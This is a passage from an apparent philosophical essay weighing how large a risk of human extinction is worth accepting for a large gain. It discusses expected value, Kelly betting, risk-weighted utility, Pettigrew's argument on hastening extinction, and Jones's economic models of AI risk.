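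Another way is to reject the principle of replacement, which allows one prize in a gamble to be replaced by an equally good one. Someone who values safety might think a certain $1,000 exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If they get either prize only when a coin lands heads, neither option is safe, and they may now prefer the chance of $3,000. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that such cases, which go back to the economist Maurice Allais, make the principle controversial. But the cases depend on a wide gap between the prizes, whereas the steps in the row are small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also give a proof that doesn't use the principle. It assumes instead that small-step trades hold for gambles as well as for plain outcomes, and that anything exactly as good as a slightly worse outcome is itself slightly worse.

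Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves reject the small-step trades because somewhere in the row, a satisfactory life becomes an unsatisfactory one. Someone sure of a satisfactory life could reasonably refuse to risk it for a slight improvement, even if the possible loss is also slight. If nobody can say exactly where the change happens, the trades may only seem plausible, like the claim that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap.

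This argument defends the cautious millionaire well, but it supports strict priority for avoiding extinction less strongly, because it shows that refusing can be reasonable without showing that accepting is wrong. It also concerns small improvements, whereas the gamble offers a very large one, and people dying of a disease it might cure are already on the wrong side of the line.

The claim that no gain could justify a *large* chance of extinction is easier to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. By common-sense standards, it would not be worth trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was. If extinction counts as zero, the trade raises expected value only if the better future is more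 than a thousand times as good as the utopia. That is impossible if value has an upper limit not far above the utopia. If the utopia has 80% of the highest possible value, no gain can justify a risk of extinction above 20%, though one could still justify a risk of 1%. On a total view with no upper limit on value, a population a little over a thousand times larger, with equally good lives, would justify even the 99.9% risk.

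### What refusing can make permanent

A more practical reason to treat extinction differently is that it is permanent. Ord (2020) stresses in *The Precipice* that existential catastrophes allow no second chances, so people have to rely on foresight instead of trial and error. If humanity delays a cure and regrets it, people can reverse that decision, but after extinction nobody is left to reverse anything.

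Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and ten years of research would show whether it would. If humanity waits for the result, it can use the technology if it is safe and abandon it if it is not. Waiting therefore removes the whole 10% risk, though the ten years carry risks and losses of their own. The benefit comes from learning something while there is still time to act on it. If research would reveal nothing, the permanence of extinction gives no extra reason to wait, because the estimate of how bad extinction would be already includes everything humanity would lose forever.

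If a world government refused the gamble by permanently banning a technology, and humanity could not achieve most of its potential good without that technology, the ban would itself be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it, even if it killed nobody. A strict priority on avoiding existential catastrophe, and not just extinction, would then count against both taking the gamble and refusing it for ever.

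Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. On this definition, whether a permanent ban is a catastrophe depends on what people could expect beforehand. If the future has an expected value of 100, and 90 of that comes from the prospect of using the technology safely one day, the ban is a catastrophe. If people were always unlikely to use the technology, so that the prospect contributed only 5, the same ban is a modest loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an extremely good event that raises expected value a "eucatastrophe". Humanity could miss an unlikely eucatastrophe, and so never have a wonderful future, without any catastrophe having occurred.

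It may also be hard to tell whether a refusal is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, while its subjects still reasonably hope it will fall. A ban that began as a pause could similarly become permanent if the institutions enforcing it became too strong to remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, as one precaution, that major international laws include a clause requiring governments to reauthorise them. A ban with such a clause would lapse unless each generation renewed it, so refusal would stay much closer to delay.

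How much deaths during a delay matter depends on whose well-being counts. A reader commenting on an essay by Decker compares a few hundred extra years of galactic civilisation with the ten billion years that extinction would destroy. On the total view, the delay is trivial. But a patient with a year to live would die before a ten-year delay ended, so for them it is the same as refusing for ever.

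### Taking away and failing to give

Most people think losing what they have is worse than missing an equal gain. This seems to be a reason to refuse the gamble, because extinction would take away what people have, while refusing would only leave things as they are.

On the total view, the contrast between a loss and a forgone gain almost disappears, because nearly all the loss from extinction is a forgone gain, namely the lives of people who would never exist. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and permanently refusing the gamble would halve the number of good lives in the future, refusing would cost 5 × 10¹⁵ lives, a loss of the same kind and half the size. Someone who dismisses those lives as a "mere" forgone gain can't then count future lives in full when explaining why extinction is so terrible.

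On the person-affecting view, extinction differs from refusing the gamble because it would take decades of life that existing people would otherwise have had, while refusal would deny them an extension. The difference is clearest for the young and healthy. Someone with a fatal illness that success would cure would die early whether humanity went extinct or refused the gamble.

Suppose that extinction would take 40 years of life from the average living person, that success would give them 40 more, and that a year taken away counts k times as much as a year added. The gamble then breaks even when the chance of extinction is 1/(1 + k). This limit is 50% if harms and benefits count equally, and 25% if harms count three times as much. For the limit to fall to 1%, harms would have to count 99 times as much as equal benefits, and for it to fall to one in a million, they would have to count 999,999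 times as much. An ordinary preference for avoiding harm therefore makes the limit stricter, but is far from giving the avoidance of harm strict priority over benefits.

Putting a heavy weight on harm is also easiest to defend when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit. It would be wrong to kill a healthy man to give someone else an extra 40 years, or even 80. In the gamble, each living person faces both the danger and the possible gain, like Bostrom's heart patient. Many patients reasonably accept a small chance of death for a much longer life. But a patient can refuse consent, while a person whose government takes the gamble may have no say.

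### The asymmetry about creating people

Another asymmetry concerns people who do not yet exist. On this view, their future misery counts against creating them, but their future happiness doesn't count in favour. According to a review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books, as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in a similar thought, that destroying humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never come into existence can't suffer from it. He later came to think that protecting humanity's future could be our most important duty.

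The asymmetry removes future happiness from both the loss that extinction would cause and the gain that success would bring, but future misery still counts. Suppose one life in a thousand is miserable on the present course, and success would lead to ten times as many people with the same proportion of miserable lives. Success would then produce ten times as much misery, and only the benefit to people now alive could offset it. As far as future people are concerned, success would therefore be worse than the present course, which is already worse than extinction under the asymmetry.

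Few people who find the asymmetry attractive want to go that far. In a milder version, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones in the same future but can't make that future better than an empty one. A mostly happy future therefore counts as neutral whether it contains ten billion people or ten trillion. Whether the gamble is justified then depends only on the interests of people now alive, who would die if it failed and live longer, healthier lives if it succeeded.

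Some people give strict priority to preventing extreme suffering rather than extinction. They hold that no amount of happiness could make up for a week of the worst possible torture. The two priorities conflict if humanity's survival carries any chance of such torture and a painless extinction would rule it out, because one then requires humanity to survive and the other favours letting it end. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing extinction because of a powerful intuition therefore has to explain why it should override this equally powerful one.

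## Choosing a decision rule for a gamble that can be lost only once

Anyone who gives up strict priority needs a rule for trading the chance of extinction against the size of the gain. The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which treats a 1% chance of losing everything as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1% of everything. Many people think this rule allows too much risk of a loss that nobody could recover from, but the alternatives they propose differ enormously in how much risk they allow.

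### Double or nothing with the world

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham should be neutral about risks to total well-being. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

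Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the two Earths had to be in separate universes, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and the copy would not double the value. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

If one Earth is worth 1, a round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. Each round therefore raises expected value by 2% but cuts the chance that anything survives by 49%.

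| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

The average keeps rising because a tiny and shrinking share of the outcomes contains a vast number of Earths. But a player who always accepts the next round never gets to enjoy them, because she always stakes them again. For any fixed number of rounds, playing one more has a higher expected value, but never stopping makes extinction certain, so no plan is best by expected value.

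Cowen compared the game to the St Petersburg paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces to a letter of 1713. In the paradox, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, although half the time the player wins only $2.

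A defender of expected value can answer the paradox by replying that no real technology offers an endless series of doublings. But even the first round is troubling, because maximizing expected value means accepting any chance of extinction below 50% in exchange for a second Earth.

Cowen (2024) reports in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* that the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024 recalled Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip a coin on "the continued existence of life on earth". The judge added that the customers' funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use. Taking them would have been wrong even at much better odds, so we can learn little from the fraud about whether expected value is the right rule for a gamble that someone is entitled to take.

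### Why a Kelly bettor never stakes everything

Kelly betting, a method from finance, gives a different reason to refuse Cowen's game. Scott Alexander explains it in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A player starts with $1,000 and may bet any part of it once a day on a coin flip, double or nothing. She guesses right 75% of the time, so every dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average. If she bets everything each day, she has about $7,600 on average after five flips, compared with $1,002.50 if she bets a dollar a day, but she also has a 76% chance of losing everything.

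The best stake, on Kelly's method, is half of what she has. If she stakes a share f of her money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Kelly's method chooses the f that makes the average logarithm of her money as large as possible:

0.75 × log(1 + f) + 0.25 × log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.5. For any even-money bet, the best share to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which in Cowen's game would be 2% of the world. If the psychic player stakes half her money each time and guesses right in 30 flips out of 40, her $1,000 becomes about $187,000. If she stakes everything each time, her chance of having any money left after 40 flips is about 1 in 100,000.

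If she stakes everything (f = 1), a loss leaves her with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of that loss, however small, makes the average minus infinity. A Kelly bettor therefore never stakes everything, even at odds of a trillion to one in her favour.

Alexander thinks bold bets on most science and technology are worth making because society can recover from the failures, as it did from leaded gasoline and thalidomide. He compares ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, with ten that each have a 50% chance of destroying the world. After the first ten, a handful of people have died in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. After the second ten, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone is dead.

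The result of this comparison depends largely on the even odds. Alexander doesn't apply Kelly's rule literally. He says we should sometimes take a bet that could destroy the world, and gives the example of the first vaccination, imagining a one in 100 billion chance that it would create a germ that killed everyone. Applied literally, the rule would have forbidden the vaccination, but it would also have had trouble recommending anything else, because refusing carries some chance of extinction too. Both options then score minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

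Kelly's method suits someone who can bet many times and choose how much to stake. Over a long series, luck evens out, and the Kelly player almost certainly ends up richer than someone who always stakes a larger or smaller share. This advantage doesn't apply to a single gamble. Humanity also usually can't stake only part of itself, though it comes closer if it can test a technology in a place from which a failure couldn't spread.

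A logarithm also describes the value of money better than the value of lives. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, an article about Bankman-Fried's approach to philanthropy, compares a guaranteed $1 billion with a gamble that pays $1.5 billion on average but has a 90% chance of paying nothing. Someone spending the money on himself should take the guaranteed billion, because he will soon run out of useful things to buy. A donor has less reason for caution, since other people's needs are much harder to exhaust. The total view counts every happy life equally, so there is no obvious reason to apply a logarithm to the number of lives.

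Alexander is right that a player who goes broke also loses the chance to make later bets, but an expected value calculation already includes that in the loss.

### An upper limit on value

If value has an upper limit, the doublings must eventually stop being worth the risk. The philosopher Vann McGee argued for such a limit in 1999, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would resolve the St Petersburg paradox and others like it.

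However, a limit on value may stop the game very late. Suppose value rises in proportion to the number of Earths, up to a maximum of ten. In Cowen's game, each of the first three rounds still raises expected value, and a player who survives them has eight Earths. Winning a fourth round would raise the value only to ten, so playing it has an expected value of 5.1, and she stops. But a player who follows this rule has an 87% chance of destroying everything in the first three rounds.

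On these assumptions, she would refuse the first round only if the present Earth were already worth more than 51% of the highest possible value. She would be more cautious if each extra Earth counted for less than the one before, as extra consumption does in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk. Because Cowen's odds are so close to even, she would then refuse the first round if the second Earth added less than 96% of the value of the first. But at a 1% risk of extinction, she would accept unless the second Earth added less than about 1% of the value of the first.

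### Giving the worse outcomes more weight

Someone could also value every Earth equally and still refuse the gamble, because she cares more about what happens if things go badly. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of such choices, risk-weighted expected utility, adds an attitude to risk to the values and probabilities of the standard theory.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) gives the example of choosing a career. Success as a musician is worth 10 to you, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth nothing. You have a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has the higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. But you might reasonably choose law, the safer career, because you have only one life in which to succeed or fail.

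To calculate the risk-weighted value, start with the worst outcome. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes,

risk-weighted value = worse value + r(chance of the better) × (better value − worse value).

If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², a 10% chance of success gets a weight of 1% and a 99% chance gets about 98%. Music is then worth 0.1 and law 0.98. Law would still be worth more if success in music were worth 90.

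If extinction is worth 0, the present course 1 and success G, the risk-weighted value of gambling is r(1 − p) × G, where p is the probability of extinction. The break-even probability is the p that makes this value equal to 1. In Cowen's game, with r(x) = x², gambling is worth 0.51² × 2, or 0.52, which is less than 1, so the player refuses. She would accept only if p were below 29%.

Buchak tentatively guesses that a reasonable person may care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, translates this limit into r(0.5) = 1/6, which corresponds to r(x) = x^k with k of about 2.6. The table gives the break-even probability for an ordinary expected-value maximiser and for two risk-averse people.

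| Value of success (present course = 1) | Expected value | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x^2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99% | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 93% |

The size of the gain affects the limit far more than the attitude to risk does. For a 1% gain, even the strongest risk aversion in the table lowers the limit by a factor of only 2.6, or about 0.4 nines. With that much risk aversion, the limit would fall to one in a million only if the gain were no more than about 2.6 millionths of what humanity already stands to have.

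The limits in the table also apply only if the present course is safe. If the present course carries a 7% risk of extinction that a successful gamble would remove, the limits for a doubling rise to 54%, 34% and 29%. They rise most for the most risk-averse person because she also gives more weight to the risk of the present course.

Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off gambles. Two sensible people may choose differently between a certain $4 and one coin flip for $10 or nothing. Offered $4,000 or a thousand such flips, nearly everyone would take the flips, because they would almost certainly pay about $5,000 in total. But wins and losses average out only if the player can continue after a loss, so repeating an extinction gamble doesn't make attitudes to risk any less important.

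### When survival is the bigger risk

Extinction is the worst outcome in the table. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds a worse one, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. He assumes the total view and measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. Ten billion people living that well for a billion years would be worth 10¹⁹, and the same number living in equally intense misery for as long would be worth −10¹⁹.

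The last column of the next table gives the weight each future receives when r(x) = x^1.5, which represents moderate risk aversion. Pettigrew illustrates this with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species but would give up a 50% chance of seeing 100 for a guarantee of seeing about 35.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
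| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value strongly favours survival. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth about a billion years of extraordinary happiness. But adjusting for risk aversion gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so extinction, which rules out both, looks like an improvement. Pettigrew finds that a moderately risk-averse person with these values should donate to a charity working for a painless end to humanity rather than one working to prevent extinction.

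Pettigrew then argues that even people who don't mind risk may have to reach this conclusion. In his example, eight climbers share one rope, and their leader must decide without consulting the others whether to try a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back. This suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

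Pettigrew doesn't claim that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject the values behind it, and says he doesn't know which lesson to draw. The conclusion holds whatever the starting probability of extinction. It may not hold if art, science and other achievements make the happy future better than its pleasures alone would. At k = 1.5 the conclusion reverses if these achievements multiply the future's value by more than about 2.5, but at k = 1.6 it still holds when they multiply it by eight.

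The result also depends on the probability he gives the happy future. If the happy future had a 1% chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10,000 chance, the ratio would still be a hundred to one, but at k = 1.5 the happy future would have nearly seven times the weight of the miserable one. Pettigrew's moderately risk-averse donor should then try to prevent extinction, though someone with k at 2.6 would still favour it. So risk aversion doesn't always count against a gamble with extinction, and someone who appeals to it has to say how likely a terrible future is.

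Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step of Pettigrew's argument. First, they see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. They explain the climbing case more simply, by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

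Their second objection is that our choices affect which people will exist, and therefore which attitudes to risk there will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties, when her life is unstable, or wait and have a different child in her thirties, when it is stable. The first child would have either a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, that child's caution counts in favour of having waited, but if she waits, the second child's love of risk counts in favour of not having waited, so she should have done the other thing in either case. Mogensen finds a related difficulty in gambles where some people exist only under some outcomes, because it makes no sense to ask how good such a gamble is for those people by their own attitude to risk.

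The third objection is the most relevant to the gamble. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Shifting probability from misery to a good or middling future is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The realistic routes to extinction, such as a world war or a runaway technology, could also leave survivors in a much worse world. A gamble that might fail in this way is riskier than one that can end only in extinction or a great gain, so its chance of ending in lasting misery needs a separate estimate.

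This objection shows that hastening extinction would be a poor policy, but it doesn't put extinction back at the bottom of the ranking. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether early extinction would be better than late extinction if those were the only options.

They also find that risk-weighted utility can penalise waiting. In their example, two planets face a 30% chance that both become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, each worth 100. With r(x) = x², neither planet is worth the risk, so humanity will choose to end itself. It can do so at once, or wait to see whether technology will let it end life on the other planet too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Acting at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it might remove a second unacceptable risk.

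This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome in which both planets are empty. That cuts the weight of the best outcome from 49% to about 12%, but the weight of the worst only from 51% to about 28%. The same feature of the theory can lead people to turn down free information, which makes the theory awkward to use for comparing gambling now with waiting to learn more. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) argue that neither expected utility nor the existing alternatives, including Buchak's, handle risk adequately.

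### Planning for the worst case

Maximin, the most cautious of the familiar rules, ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It gives no guidance in the simple gamble, because extinction is the worst possible outcome whether humanity gambles or refuses. If a long, miserable future is also possible, maximin favours immediate extinction, because only that would be certain to prevent such a future. Buchak calls the rule unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well.

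The precautionary principle is common in environmental policy. Under its weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether to take the gamble. The strong form requires serious precautions whenever we can't rule out serious harm.

Critics of the strong form of the precautionary principle complain that nobody has justified it properly and that its terms are vague. It also has a sharp threshold, so it requires no precaution against a harm just short of "serious" and a great deal against a slightly worse one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it turns a common error into policy, the tendency to focus on how bad a harm would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Its most damaging fault for the gamble is that it seems to forbid both accepting and refusing, because precautions carry risks too and refusing also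 carries some chance of extinction.

Buchak offers her own theory as a replacement, because it keeps much of the caution but still counts the benefits that precautions give up. In her example, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000, and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1% but gives up the benefit. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, at −25 against −100. If r(x) = x^2.5, which is close to the most cautious attitude she thinks reasonable, limiting emissions scores higher, at about −248 against −764. Buchak thinks we should assume such caution when the people who bear the risk are mostly in the future and we can't know their attitudes to risk.

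### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wants this principle to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He wrote the piece after *Nature* published an editorial dismissing talk of existential risk from AI, while some leading scientists in the field were warning of it.

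Price's argument rests on the consequences of being wrong. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Heeding a false warning of extinction wastes effort and perhaps delays a benefit, but ignoring a true one could kill everybody. Price concludes that those who want to set the warning aside should bear most of the burden of proof and should ask how likely they are to be wrong.

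This is persuasive about which risks deserve attention, but a risk that deserves attention can still be worth taking. A patient should hear about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in surgery, and may then sensibly agree to the operation. Price does suggest a limit on acceptable risk. Commercial airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights. He calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the risk to accept from AI that threatens the species. His principle explains why the limit should be low, but he takes the figure from aviation without weighing the loss against the gain.

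Taken too far, the principle invites Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You don't believe him, so he raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, despite your tiny credence in his promise. Someone who wants to stop a project can similarly claim that it might end humanity. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

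Price replies first that any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, which gives us a reason to ignore the stranger in the street. His second reply is that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This works for any gamble with a risk of around 1%, since nobody needs an exotic theory to worry about that. It doesn't help with a project whose risk might be one in a trillion. For that project, only the first reply is left, and experts can disagree by several orders of magnitude about the probability of an event that nobody has observed.

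Conversely, a promise of a large enough gain can lead us to accept a very high risk of extinction. If success were worth a trillion times the present course, maximizing expected value would mean accepting the gamble unless extinction were almost certain. Even with r(x) = x^2.6, the highest acceptable p would be about 99.998%. An upper limit on value prevents this, provided the present course is already worth a fair share of the highest possible value.

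Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the first good for sure. He defends a version limited to rescues, which he says is compatible with some ways of discounting very small probabilities and with some kinds of risk aversion. He suggests that even if fanaticism is true, people may often be right to be reluctant when someone asks them to act on it.

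## Calculating the highest risk worth taking

Suppose that refusing the gamble for ever would lead to a future worth S, that success would add a gain G, and that extinction is worth zero. With a probability p of extinction, gambling has an expected value of (1 − p) × (S + G). Setting this equal to S gives the break-even probability:

p* = G / (S + G)

S is also an expected value, so it already accounts for the dangers of the present course. If success would double the value of the future, G equals S and the limit is 50%. For small gains, the limit is approximately G divided by S. Expected value alone therefore supports a standard of nine nines, or a risk of one in a billion, only if the gain is about a billionth of S, comparable to 1.3 extra seconds for a person with 40 years left to live.

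The highest risk worth taking for a cure for disease depends on whether later generations would have found the cure anyway. Suppose it would give each of the eight billion people now alive 40 more years, or 320 billion years of life in total, and that humanity's future would otherwise contain 10¹⁶ lives of 80 years each. If later generations would have found the cure anyway, only people now alive would gain from the gamble. The gain would be 0.4 millionths of the future, and the limit would be one in 2.5 million, or 6.4 nines. If later generations would never have found it, they would also live 40 years longer because of the gamble. The future would then be 50% better, and the limit would be 33%.

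Failure might also be worse than extinction. If failure would lead to a future as bad as the present course is good, the highest risk worth taking to double the future's value falls from 50% to 33%.

### Faster growth for a yearly risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a constant chance δ of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it. If humanity survives, people then live for ever at the consumption level they have reached.

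One more year of use raises consumption by g, which is 10%. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, and the size of that loss depends on how much people value being alive. Jones measures this by v(c), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. The extra year is worth its risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and the best time to stop is when

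v(c) = g/δ

If δ is 1%, the first year of use costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worthwhile. As people become richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10, where the cost equals the gain. If δ is 2%, even the first year costs 12% and brings 10%, so society should never switch the AI on. The highest annual risk at which the first year is worthwhile is about 1.7%.

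How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much. The table gives Jones's results for an annual risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
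|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones admits he made up the two annual risks for illustration. At γ = 1, a lower annual risk leads society to accept a higher total risk. If δ were 0.5% instead of 1%, then under the same condition people would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the total risk would stay close to 5%.

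### Why a ceiling on well-being matters

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. On a scale where death is zero, Jones's numbers with γ = 2 give a score of 6 to life at today's American consumption and 7 to life with infinite consumption. More consumption can therefore raise well-being by at most a sixth, and the break-even formula puts the highest risk worth taking at 1/7, or 14%. At γ = 3, today's life still scores 6 but the ceiling is 6.5, so that risk falls to 1/13, or 7.7%.

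These limits are still too high, because consumption would grow without the AI too. In Jones's second model, the economy grows by 2% a year without the AI, and the AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a risk every year. Infinite consumption justifies a risk of up to 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that many economists favour values of γ above 1.

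The working paper also covers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

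At γ = 2 or 3, longer lives raise the limit far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change people's chances of staying alive. A rich person gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another decade of life. The model discounts future well-being at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving the 1% death rate reduces the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable, which justifies a 25% risk even for someone who gets nothing from extra consumption.

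Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. Jones lowers the discount rate so that distant generations count for much more. Without longer lives, the limit for unlimited consumption at γ = 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, and it would reach zero if the future counted in full. With longer lives, it rises from 27% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that the population grows faster for ever when fewer people die. If the same number of people were born each year instead, doubling their lifespans would double the population, and the limit without discounting would be 50%.

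### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below the limit may still be worth reducing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policy typically places on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that society gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

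The right amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with an extinction risk between zero and 2%, and varied how much of that risk could be removed and at what cost. On average, the best choice was to spend 8% of GDP. The best choice was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but nothing in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. Jones placed no value on future generations in these simulations. Counting one further generation of the same size raised the average to 18%.

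Under Jones's earlier model, many of the risks in these simulations would be worth taking in exchange for fast growth. The break-even probability is the highest risk worth taking when nobody can reasonably make the gamble safer. A project's 1% risk might be well below that limit, but it would be foolish to go ahead if a few months' work could cut the risk to 0.1%.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

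In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson states a limit without calculating it. His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it "might be as high as 0.02", which is equivalent to 1.7 nines of safety.

The break-even formula shows how large a gain this limit implies. If Aaronson maximises expected value, he must think the answers would make the future about 2% better. If he is risk-averse and gives success a weight of (1 − p)², he must think they would make it about 4% better. Someone who would accept at most a 2% risk but believes the answers would double the value of the future must be much more risk-averse or have some other reason for caution.

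Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger from AI, but he explained that he meant the danger he would accept. His estimate of the chance that the AI race will play a central part in human extinction also happens to be about 2%. He gives a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity, and favours going ahead with AI research, though with extreme caution. His view therefore depends both on the answers to great questions and on his expectation that AI will remove some of the danger on the present course.

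### How longer lives lead to a limit of 97%

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reaches a much higher limit by counting years of life for people now alive. Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

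(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. This is the break-even formula with S = 40 and G = 1,360. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life is now, it is 67%.

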